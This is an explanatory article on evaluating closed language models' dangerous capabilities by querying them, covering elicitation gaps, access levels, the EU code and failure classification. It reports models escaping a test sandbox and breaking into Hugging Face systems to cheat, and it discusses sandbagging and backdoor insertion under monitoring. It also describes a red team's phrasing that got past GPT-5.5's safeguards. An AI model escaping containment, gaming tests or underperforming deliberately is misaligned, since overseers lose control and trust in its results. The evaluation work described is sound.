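# Measuring dangerous capabilities of closed language models by query alone

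## What query-only elicitation measures

Query-only elicitation means finding out what a language model can do by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, which people use to answer questions, write software and operate computers. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Many developers of leading models keep the weights on their own servers and sell a service that lets customers send text and get text back. A model that outsiders can reach only through its developer's service is called a closed model.

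People outside the company may still need to know what the model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and that potential adopters use them to find out which tasks it could automate. Tests for dangerous capabilities serve the first purpose.

### Dangerous capabilities

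*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, defines a dangerous capability as a skill that substantially weakens a barrier that currently keeps a particular actor from causing a particular harm. A model can therefore be good at something difficult without being dangerous, and the same answer can matter much more for one actor than for another. An explanation of uranium enrichment, for example, does little for someone without centrifuges.

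Most of the testing falls into four areas. In cyber, the worry is a model that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems. CSIS expects harm soonest there, because the whole operation happens on computers and developers can easily train skills that a machine can check. In biology and chemistry, the worry is advice that helps someone make a pathogen or a poison, though the user still needs materials and a laboratory. Autonomous action covers models that carry out long tasks on their own. It includes self-proliferation, a model's ability to spread copies of itself, which *FUSE* (2026) lists among the subjects of earlier dangerous-capability tests. The fourth area is persuasion. A model can write any amount of propaganda, but someone still has to get it to an audience.

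### Capability and propensity

A model's capabilities are what it can do, while its propensities are what it tends to do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats them as separate sources of risk. In the summary by the law firm BCLP, offensive cyber skill is an example of a capability and misalignment with human intent is an example of a propensity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise defines misalignment as the propensity to use one's capabilities against human intentions, values or norms.

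Dangerous capability and a tendency to misbehave unasked can occur separately. An obedient model may help a criminal, and an unruly one may be too weak to hurt anybody. The two can also occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. As CSIS recounts, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get information that helped them cheat on the test. A capability test measures whether a model has such skill, and different tests are needed to find out whether it would use that skill unasked.

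An evaluator can observe a model's capability only through its behaviour, which also depends on propensity. A model that declines to write an attack scores zero on that exercise, and the zero reflects its tendency to refuse. A model may also perform below its ability on an evaluation, either strategically or because it was trained to, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) separates three claims about what a model can do: that a capability is completely absent, partly present, or robustly present. It offers two ways to make these claims precise. Under the first, a model *f* has capability *g* over a domain *A* if its outputs approximate *g* for the inputs in *A*. Under the second, the model has the capability if some circuit inside it can perform the computation, whether or not that circuit is ever active.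 An evaluator who can only send queries has to use the first definition. Complete absence is then by far the hardest of the three claims to establish, because it covers every input she has not sent.

### The parts of a test

A language model reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. A token count measures how much work the model did and, because developers usually charge by the token, roughly what the work cost. The prompt is the text the evaluator sends.

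On its own, the model can only write text. A scaffold is a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. When the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it on a sealed-off computer and returns the result as new input. The model then writes the next command. A run, which is one complete attempt at one task, continues until the model submits an answer or reaches its token budget, the total text the run may use.

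Suppose an evaluator has $20,000, a closed model and 160 hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model must break into a small practice system and find a hidden string of characters, called the flag. A simple comparison shows whether the model's answer is correct. At $10 a run, the budget covers 2,000 runs, enough for twelve passes through all the exercises with $800 left over.

She will want to use some of those runs to improve her prompt and scaffold, so she has to divide the exercises into a development set and a test set. If she tried ten prompts on all 160 exercises and reported the best score, that score would partly reflect luck on those particular exercises. Instead, she makes her improvements on the development set and measures the result once on the test set. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,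 Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls failing to keep the two sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

### Why a plain question underestimates a model

Elicitation is work done after training to bring out the best performance a model can reach on a task. It is needed in a hacking exercise, for example, because a model asked in one plain message how to break into a system must write the whole attack without seeing the target or being able to tell if a step fails. With a scaffold, the same model with the same weights can inspect the target, try something, read the error message and try something else.

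The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in this way across several areas of risk. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts
- tools such as a command line or internet access
- generating several answers and choosing the best
- scaffolds that guide the model through repeated refinement
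- set-ups in which several copies of the model criticise each other's work

AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as training the model with five to twenty times the compute would. An evaluator who skips them may get results typical of a much smaller model.

Elicitation need not always aim for a model's best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks only for a level of performance that suits the question, and an evaluator who wants to know how a model serves ordinary customers should test it roughly as those customers use it. For dangerous capabilities, the relevant user is often someone skilled and determined who would also work to elicit them. Malicious actors differ in technical skill and in how much computing they can pay for, so "the best performance" always means the best that a particular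 actor could get.

It follows that a score belongs to a model together with a way of testing it. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) writes the measured quantity as

*A*(*M*, π; *D*, *I*, *E*, *H*, *B*),

the expected success rate of model *M* under protocol π, given the distribution of tasks *D*, the information *I* that the model can see, the environment *E*, the harness *H* (another word for scaffold) and the budget *B*. Change any of these and the number may change while *M* stays put. *Frontier Lag* (2026) puts the point more bluntly: a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration. The paper cites work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, in which elicitation made much more difference on certain tasks than the step from one model version to another. The research group Epoch AI had a similar experience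 with a popular programming benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The change log of Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that in February 2026 the group upgraded its scaffolding, environments and token limits, and that the scores of the models it tested again rose significantly.

The difference between the score an evaluator obtained and the score that better elicitation would obtain is the elicitation gap. To write it down, hold the model, the tasks and the rule for scoring them fixed, and let *c* stand for everything the evaluator may vary: prompt, tools, scaffold, budget. If *A*(*c*) is the expected success rate under her choice, the gap is

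max *A*(*c*′) − *A*(*c*),

where *c*′ ranges over all the choices she is willing to count, for instance those that a well-funded criminal group could afford.

### What the evaluator can see

How well she can search those choices depends on her access to the model. Black-box access, the only kind that query-only testing uses, is the ability to send inputs and read outputs without seeing the model's internals. White-box access is full access to the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a text) and the gradients. Grey-box access adds limited extras to black-box access, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, or fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples) through the developer's service. The terms come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper,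 Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies them to outside scrutiny of AI.

Lack of access to gradients is the biggest handicap for anyone trying to find better inputs. A gradient shows how quickly a small change to each number in the model's internal representation of the input would raise or lower some target, such as the probability of a certain answer. One calculation gives this information for all the numbers at once, including for changes nobody has tried. Without gradients, the evaluator has only the scores of the inputs she has already tried, and must guess from their pattern how a new one will score. This kind of search is called gradient-free optimisation, and it requires more runs for each new piece of information. In the example, comparing two prompts on 40 exercises, with one run each, costs $800.

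This handicap is smaller for language than for images. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a small step along a gradient rarely produces a valid one, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods compete well against language models. Their comparison is also about attacks, meaning inputs that make a system misbehave. It is less clear how much gradients would help with a forty-step hacking task in which half the steps happen on another computer.

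### What a success shows and what a failure leaves open

Suppose the model finds the flag in 48 of the 160 exercises on the first pass. This shows that it can solve those 48 with this prompt, scaffold and budget. The 112 failures leave open whether it can solve the rest. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of tokens, misread the instructions or refused, or the scaffold may have cut off a crucial line of output.

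Successes need to be verified before they count as strong evidence of capability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of models that look up benchmark answers online or find solution files left in the test environment, and a flag copied from such a file doesn't show that the model can hack. A model may also have seen the exercise and its answer during training.

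With that condition, a query-only score is a lower bound on what the model could score on the same test. The evaluator's own configuration *c* is one of the configurations over which the maximum above is taken, so *A*(*c*) cannot exceed that maximum, and the elicitation gap cannot be negative. She does not learn how large the gap is. Finding a better configuration proves that the gap was above zero, but failing to find one proves little, because no finite number of queries can rule out a better input without further assumptions. Her 30 per cent is also an estimate of *A*(*c*) and might be somewhat too high by chance, so a careful evaluator sets the bound a little below the score she observed.

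*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a score can understate a model's capability. The researchers gave six models much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per run added an average of 11.7 percentage points, plus or minus 11.0. The sample had only twelve problems, and a run earned credit if any of its submissions was right, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a budget hundreds of times the usual one added only 0.3 points. But on 71 hacking exercises from a related data set, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so some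 failures under a smaller budget would have reflected a shortage of tokens rather than inability.

The lower bound applies only to performance on the test. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Epoch AI re-ran, tests whether a model can repair faults in real open-source programs, and an automated grader checks the repairs. METR (2026) had four maintainers, who decide what goes into such programs, review 296 AI-written changes from three of these projects. According to The Decoder, about half of the changes that had passed the automated grader would not have made it into the program. The maintainers also approved only 68 per cent of 47 human-written changes that the projects had in fact accepted, and METR scales its scores to that baseline. A score could therefore be a valid lower bound on passing the grader and still be far too high as an estimate of usable work.

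It is uncertain how much of this applies to attacks. Some of the maintainers' objections concerned code quality, which matters little to an intruder. Other changes failed at their main function or broke something else in the program, and those faults would stop an intruder too.

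## Stating the claim and securing the access

An evaluator has to decide who is using the model and what for before she sends her first query, because whether a flaw in the model's work matters depends on both. She also needs these answers to decide how hard to try and what to ask the developer for. Her claim has to be specific enough that it could be proved wrong, such as "A small criminal group with a month and $20,000 could not get this model to solve more than 40 per cent of exercises like these." A set of 160 exercises could not support or refute a claim as broad as "This model is dangerous at hacking."

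### From a worry to a number

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from a nonprofit that works on AI safety, divides a capability evaluation into four steps:

1. Specify a risk metric, a measure of the harm itself. Redwood's example is the number of backdoors (deliberate security holes) that a model inserts into a company's code each month.
2. Construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous work or contains easier parts of it.
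3. Elicit the best performance the model can reach on the proxy task.
4. Extrapolate from that performance to a bound on the risk metric.

In the backdoor example, researchers wrote programming problems in which a monitored model could try to insert a backdoor. A red team (people acting as attackers) prompted the model to carry out promising attacks. The researchers then used the results to conservatively estimate how many backdoors would get past the monitoring in real use.

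For the evaluator with the hacking exercises, the risk metric might be the number of successful break-ins per month that the model makes possible, and the 160 exercises are the proxy. Starting at step two, by picking an available benchmark and looking for a matching risk later, usually produces a precise score without a clear definition of the risk it is supposed to measure.

### Whose effort the test stands in for

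Redwood Research wants the result to be an upper bound, a score the model will not exceed in a particular deployment. A query-only score is by itself only a lower bound. To claim an upper bound, the evaluator needs a further argument, which Redwood calls human-bounding elicitation. A test team stands in for the users the evaluator is worried about. If the team is at least as able as those users, the users should not get more out of the model than the team did.

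In symbols, let *C*ₐ be all the configurations that actor *a* could devise and pay for, and let *c*ₑ be the one the evaluator ended up with. She has estimated *A*(*c*ₑ), and she wants to claim that

*A*(*c*ₑ) ≥ max *A*(*c*), where *c* ranges over *C*ₐ.

No number of queries proves this inequality, so Redwood supports it by comparing labour and skill. It imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team is larger than the likely pool of such terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. The team has to be compared with the whole pool because many amateurs trying different things will search more widely than any one of them. The contractors would not outmatch everyone who tinkers with models in public, but Redwood argues that they don't need to, because they can read whatever those people publish, just as the terrorists can.

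The bound also goes out of date as scaffolds improve. Redwood therefore limits the argument to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and suggests repeating the evaluation at intervals. Repeating it is more useful for a closed model than for one with published weights, because the developer can still restrict the service if a later result is worse. An outside evaluator should date her claim and keep her scaffold so that someone can repeat the evaluation.

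Redwood separately addresses the risk that the model itself will perform worse in the test than in use. Fine-tuning is one of the main checks for this.

The actor the evaluator chooses to simulate determines how much effort, expertise and computing she should allow. A novice can download a good public scaffold but can't correct the model's mistakes. To simulate a novice, the evaluator may use any public tool, but she has to keep her own knowledge out of the prompts. If she tells the model to look at how a website stores its passwords, the score partly measures her expertise.

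A skilled group would supply such hints and also build its own tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how AISI's expert red team, testing the safeguards on GPT-5.5, found a way of phrasing requests that got past them on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. The team then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build a harness that inserted this phrasing into the conversation and preserved it from turn to turn. Testing with simple prompts would have supported only a narrower claim, about attackers who use nothing more sophisticated.

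A state could employ hundreds of specialists, and it might steal the weights and then train the model further. One evaluator with $20,000 cannot reproduce that effort, so her score can help set a lower bound on what a state could do, but not an upper bound.

The evaluator's budget should also match the attacker's, measured per target. A budget of $20,000 comes to $125 for each of the evaluator's 160 exercises, while a criminal group could spend the whole sum on one victim. OpenAI warns that a test with too small a budget can miss an attack, and that one with too large a budget can exaggerate how likely or severe the problem is. The company has an obvious interest in the second warning, but a success that took a million dollars of computing does tell us little about what an attacker with little money could do.

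She also has to decide what kind of claim to make. OpenAI distinguishes claims about capability, safeguards and how models compare. To measure capability, she should use the strongest credible set-up. To compare two models, she should hold the tasks, scoring, budget and harness fixed or choose a standard set of harnesses in advance, even though a shared harness may not bring out either model's best performance. To test safeguards, she should leave them on and attack them. One batch of runs will rarely support all three kinds of claim, and each kind requires different access.

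### What the developer can grant

An ordinary customer's account is poorly suited to measuring capability, because the service's safeguards can hide what the model can do and its usage limits may keep the sample too small. Pre-release access can remove both obstacles. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a developer can offer into access to the model, information about it and time to work. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below.

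| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries; helpful-only versions; versions saved during training; visible reasoning; safety classifiers that evaluators can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control of sampling; token probabilities; the classifiers' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; full access to the classifiers |
| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt; brief statements about internal tests; how safeguards work and perform | Tool configurations; settings used in deployment; detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data; design of the scaffold; full internal reports and transcripts |
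| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

(The system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places before every conversation.)

AL1 is black-box access, but it gives evaluators much more than a customer gets. The time allowed at each level is less clear. Charnock and colleagues give AL1 and AL2 the same 20-day minimum, but describe evaluators at AL1 as having too little time to design their own tests or repeat failed ones.

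A query-only evaluator probably gains most from access to the helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. Criminals will not normally have this version, but it represents a model whose refusals they have bypassed, so it suits a claim about what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Redwood cautions that such a version may keep some aversion to harmful tasks, so evaluators still need to check for refusals.

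Safety classifiers are separate programs that read the model's inputs or outputs and block what looks dangerous. Because they are separate, they can still interfere with a helpful-only version of the model, so the evaluator has to ask for that version and for the classifiers to be turned off. If she can turn them on and off, she can run the same exercise both ways and see how much the classifiers lower the score.

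Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but developers may show customers only part of it or none. An evaluator who sees all of it can often distinguish a model that lacked the knowledge to proceed from one that had it but withheld it. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, have used reasoning traces in their evaluations of its models since GPT-5. The traces are not conclusive, since a model's written reasoning may omit some of what determined its answer.

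Token probabilities, which are part of AL2, reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30 per cent of the time. If it answers at once, the evaluator can get that figure from a single query. Without the probabilities she has to repeat the question, and after 100 queries her estimate still has a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 percentage points. Token probabilities save far fewer queries in a hacking exercise. The model can reach the flag by many routes, and its success depends on how another computer responds, so no single token's probability gives the chance of success.

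Rate limits, which cap how much a customer may send in a given time, can make an evaluation take weeks. If each run takes two hours and the service allows five at once, 2,000 runs take 800 hours, or 33 days without a break. That is longer than 20 business days, which span four weeks. The evaluator therefore needs to negotiate the limit along with the price.

She also needs the developer to hold the model version fixed. If the developer updates the model between her first prompt and her tenth, she can't tell whether the new prompt helped. A fixed version also lets others repeat her work. But before a release the developer is still changing the model, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the version customers eventually get may differ a good deal from the fixed version she tested.

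In a few days, evaluators can try basic prompts and run existing benchmarks. Charnock and colleagues judge that even three weeks is usually too short to build a scaffold, adapt a test or rerun one that broke. They report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of Anthropic's 2025 models.

Information from the developer can make up for some of the lost time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks when the harness condensed the earlier part of a long run and kept the important information. An outside evaluator who doesn't know this may take a week to discover it, or may never do so. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on eliciting its models. It also once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was useful, though METR had to take the company's word for it.

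### The dispute over black-box access

Even generous query-only access may not be enough. In 2024, when outside audits of closed models consisted mostly of queries, Casper and colleagues argued that it was not. Queries can cover only a fraction of possible inputs, so evaluators can miss failures that ordinary tests don't trigger. A developer who knows the test can train the model to do well on it without fixing the underlying fault. An outsider who sees only the final output cannot study the model separately from its filters.

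Private exercises and switchable classifiers solve some of these problems. The number of possible inputs remains a problem, but it matters less for a claim about a fixed set of exercises and a particular actor, because that actor has to search the same space, usually with the same kind of access. If the actor can also only send queries, he can't elicit an ability that only gradients would reveal, unless he finds the right input by chance.

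Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare current practice to asking a machine whether it is safe. The comparison is unfair to hacking exercises, where evaluators check whether the model broke into the target system, but it better describes tests that rely on what a model writes about its own intentions.

The evidence for giving evaluators more than query access comes mainly from models whose weights are public. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which methods that alter a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities that queries had missed entirely. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, so nobody outside the companies knows how much more it would reveal there.

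Developers have reasons to limit the access they give evaluators. An evaluator can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. Evaluators could also use the helpful-only version to help with a real cyberattack, or accidentally leak the methods that got past the safeguards. People who evaluate several companies' models may unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. Staff also have to spend time setting up and supervising the access, and outside testing can delay a release.

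A developer can reduce these risks by letting outsiders run analyses on the model through an interface from which they cannot copy the weights, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Charnock and colleagues also propose expiring accounts, confidentiality agreements and a single member of staff to handle the evaluators' requests, and conclude that AL2 is clearly achievable. Much of their support comes from analogies with other industries, and they concede that some of the technical protections are still too slow or cumbersome for wide use. But most of what a query-only evaluator wants, such as higher rate limits, a fixed model version and more testing time, reveals nothing secret. Access to a helpful-only model is harder to grant safely because criminals would want it too.

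### What the European code requires

The EU's code of practice turns some of these requests into obligations for developers who sign it. The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer is exempt only if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator.

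The code requires that the outsiders get "appropriate" access, a fairly open term that can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and regard AL1 as the minimum.

Appendix 3.4 is more definite. On their reading, it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. It also requires developers to supply the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where these suit the risk and the method.

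The support for helpful-only access is weaker. Measure 3.5 requires developers to give outsiders the model versions with the fewest safety measures, together with their reasoning, but it concerns monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. This is sensible, but a developer's lawyers could resist it, and Charnock and colleagues accept that the code can be read in more than one way.

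### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, two developers promised to go much further. Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on such terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

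Anthropic's other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. A third evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, will work through its AI business, Faculty. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

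OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

The terms give assessors less access than employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to staff. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors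 can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise, which seems right given these terms. Anthropic has come closer with METR, though with only one evaluator so far.

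Still, both programmes show that on-site work is possible. Only a year earlier, Tlaie and Farrell had called it the preferred but "currently unfeasible" format. The programmes are less useful for measuring dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they mainly cover what models tend to do rather than what they can do. SecureBio's review is closer to the subject, but it examines a chapter of Anthropic's report. Most people who want to measure what a closed model can do will continue to query it from outside.

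### The running example

The evaluator with $20,000 chooses as her actor a small, competent criminal group that can only send queries and has about a month and the same budget. She asks the developer for a helpful-only version, disabled classifiers, visible reasoning, a fixed model version and 20 business days of access. If the developer refuses the first two, she can still test, but her claim can cover only what the public service lets through.

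She divides the 160 exercises into 100 for development and 60 for the test. Development gets more because she will compare many prompts and scaffolds there, though the smaller test set makes the final result less precise. She assigns exercises at random within each level of difficulty, so that neither set is easier. She keeps near-copies of an exercise in the same set, since a trick she learned on one during development would otherwise raise the test score on another.

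At $10 a run, a pass through the development set costs $1,000 and a pass through the test set costs $600. The evaluator sets aside at least $600 at the start so that she isn't tempted to spend it on one more improvement. She also writes down the criminal actor in her claim, the rule for success and the most that a single run may cost, and gives a dated copy to a colleague. She can still change the prompt if the first scores are disappointing, but the copy would reveal any change to the actor.

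## Removing failures that say nothing about ability

The evaluator's first pass through her 100 development exercises costs $1,000, and the model finds 38 flags. Before she tries to raise that score, she needs to know why the other 62 runs failed. If the connection dropped during a run, for example, a better prompt would not have helped, and the failure doesn't show whether the model can hack.

### Starting from a competent baseline

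The first configuration has to be good enough that its failures are worth studying. In its March 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation, METR requires at least that the model can reason in writing before it acts, use a command line and see the output, and handle tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can process at once). If the model follows instructions or uses tools noticeably worse than earlier models did, the set-up needs more work. METR also asks for basic fine-tuning. A query-only evaluator can't do this, but developers now usually train their models to follow instructions and use tools before selling access to them.

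AISI published its protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, built around a checklist for its researchers. They establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also guard against leaks between development and test data, and against differences in kind between the two. They report both positive and negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. An outside evaluator can also use such a record to show how hard she searched.

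The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers evaluators to AISI's protocol for separating data and recommends three sets with no tasks in common. Evaluators try things by hand on an exploratory set of two to five tasks, improve the set-up on a tuning set of 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks, and report results from the remaining 20 to 30 per cent. These sizes are rules of thumb, and the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentages.

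The evaluator in the example has only two sets, so she runs a $50 pilot on five development exercises before the full pass. This departs from the rule but leaves the test set untouched. She uses the pilot to check whether the scaffold saves its logs and whether the checker accepts a correct flag. She can also roughly compare the results with any scores the developer has reported. A large discrepancy may mean that the service is running a degraded version of the model, such as one whose weights the provider stores at lower precision to save money.

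### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of a run: the instructions, what the model wrote, the commands it issued and the results. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from October 2025, describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted each of 71 hacking exercises ten times. The researchers read a sample of failed runs, measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and then searched for particular phrases and behaviours.

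The researchers found the worst problem by looking at transcript lengths. About 30 per cent of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and 95 per cent of B4's messages in them were variants of the same refusal. B4 usually entered the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The researchers concluded that they could not comment on B4's ability to solve exercises it had never attempted.

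Other models made an attempt and then stopped. One wrote a farewell explaining that it had no access to the program files it was supposed to analyse. An evaluator has to check whether the files were missing, which would mean the exercise is broken, or whether the model gave up. The logs also showed that two models had hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to high.

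Thousands of transcripts are too many to read in full. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, suggest supplementing a random sample with deliberately chosen runs, such as failures on tasks the model should have managed, runs that hit tool errors or token limits, and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

Their worked example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Some failed transcripts contained refusals, but a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" could not find them reliably. The researchers therefore had a language model sort whole transcripts into four groups:

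- no refusal
- partial refusal, followed by meaningful progress
- indirect refusal, where the model avoids the task without openly declining it
- critical refusal, where it never attempts the task

The labels matched a researcher's own on 99 per cent of a validation sample. However, deciding whether a failure reflects inability takes more judgement than deciding whether a model refused, which is fairly clear-cut.

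CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. The evaluator has only 62 failures, so she can read them all in about three working days, at 20 minutes each.

### METR's three classes

METR sorts failures by how easily someone could prevent them, and treats each class differently.

| Class | Examples | During development | On the test set |
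|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy repair exists and would work on almost any task | The scaffold cuts off the instructions; the model refuses; it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left | Repair all of them | Repair and rerun, repair and continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious repair exists | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the run | Make a good-faith effort to improve | Leave as failures |
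| Trade-off: an easy repair exists for this task but may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browsing tool misreads one unusual site | Repair at least the most important types | Leave as failures, unless the evaluator chose during development to treat that type as spurious |

Similar failures can belong to different classes. METR counts it as a spurious failure when a model abandons a task with most of its budget unused, but as a trade-off when a model drops one approach too easily, because a model told never to drop an approach may waste the whole run on a hopeless one. Missing knowledge is a spurious failure if a line in the prompt about how the tools work would help on every task, but a real failure if the model needs a hint about one particular exercise.

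METR adds three tests for failures that come from a model's habits. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake. It should be possible to train OpenAI's GPT-4 to identify examples with high accuracy. The mistake should also recur, mostly in the same direction, as when a model always assumes tasks are easier than they are.

Agents still often stop early. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by joelbkr, reports that on a benchmark that gives agents ten hours to train a small language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the author guesses that prompting agents not to give up early could moderately improve their performance.

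### Why some repairs are allowed on the test set

The evaluator can repair a failure on the test set if the same repair would work on almost any exercise. She is supposed to use the test set only once so that she doesn't fit her set-up to its particular exercises, and a general repair doesn't do that. For example, restoring a dropped connection uses nothing she learned about the exercise. The criminal group in her claim would have restored it too, so the repaired configuration belongs among those the group could use.

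Suppose instead that the model fails because it misunderstands a cipher. To fix that, she would have to explain the cipher, which she knows to do only because she has seen this exercise. The new score would partly measure her skill and would not predict how the model does on the next exercise. She may try to improve its grasp of ciphers in general during development, but she has to leave such failures uncorrected once the test has begun.

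How easy a repair is depends on the actor. A competent group with a month to spare will notice that its scaffold is cutting off instructions, but a novice may not. An evaluator simulating a novice should therefore fix the bugs in her own test equipment but leave any failure that a novice with a public scaffold would not manage to fix.

### How well the classes have held up

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the three classes behave as expected.

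Later in 2024 METR applied them to 152 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It classed 78 (51 per cent) as spurious, 6 (4 per cent) as trade-offs and 68 (45 per cent) as real. It then tried to repair ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to a conclusion its reasoning didn't support. The researchers rewound each run to that point and resampled the model's next action until they got one without the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. In three of the other six, the model got stuck repeating the same action until its tokens ran out.

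This modestly supports the method. Four of the ten runs succeeded after the repair, though some of them may have succeeded because they had another try. The other six still failed, so counting every spurious failure as a success would have overstated the score. The 51 per cent figure comes from a 2024 model in a simple scaffold and can't be used to estimate the share for a current model.

In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR traced some failures to tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the agent lacked. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The time horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR called this removal "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failed runs. Checking only failures can raise the score but never lower it, because it misses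 flaws that let the model succeed unfairly.

An evaluator should therefore read some successes as well. METR asks for more caution in removing successes than failures, because a developer could lower a worrying score by calling successes spurious. It recommends altering and rerunning a task only if there is a clear bug or if a new human attempt shows that the task has become significantly easier. A claim that the model memorised a solution needs separate evidence.

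METR's *Resources* still labels the guidelines version 0.1, and acknowledges that misclassified failures can push the estimate either way.

### Refusals as missing data

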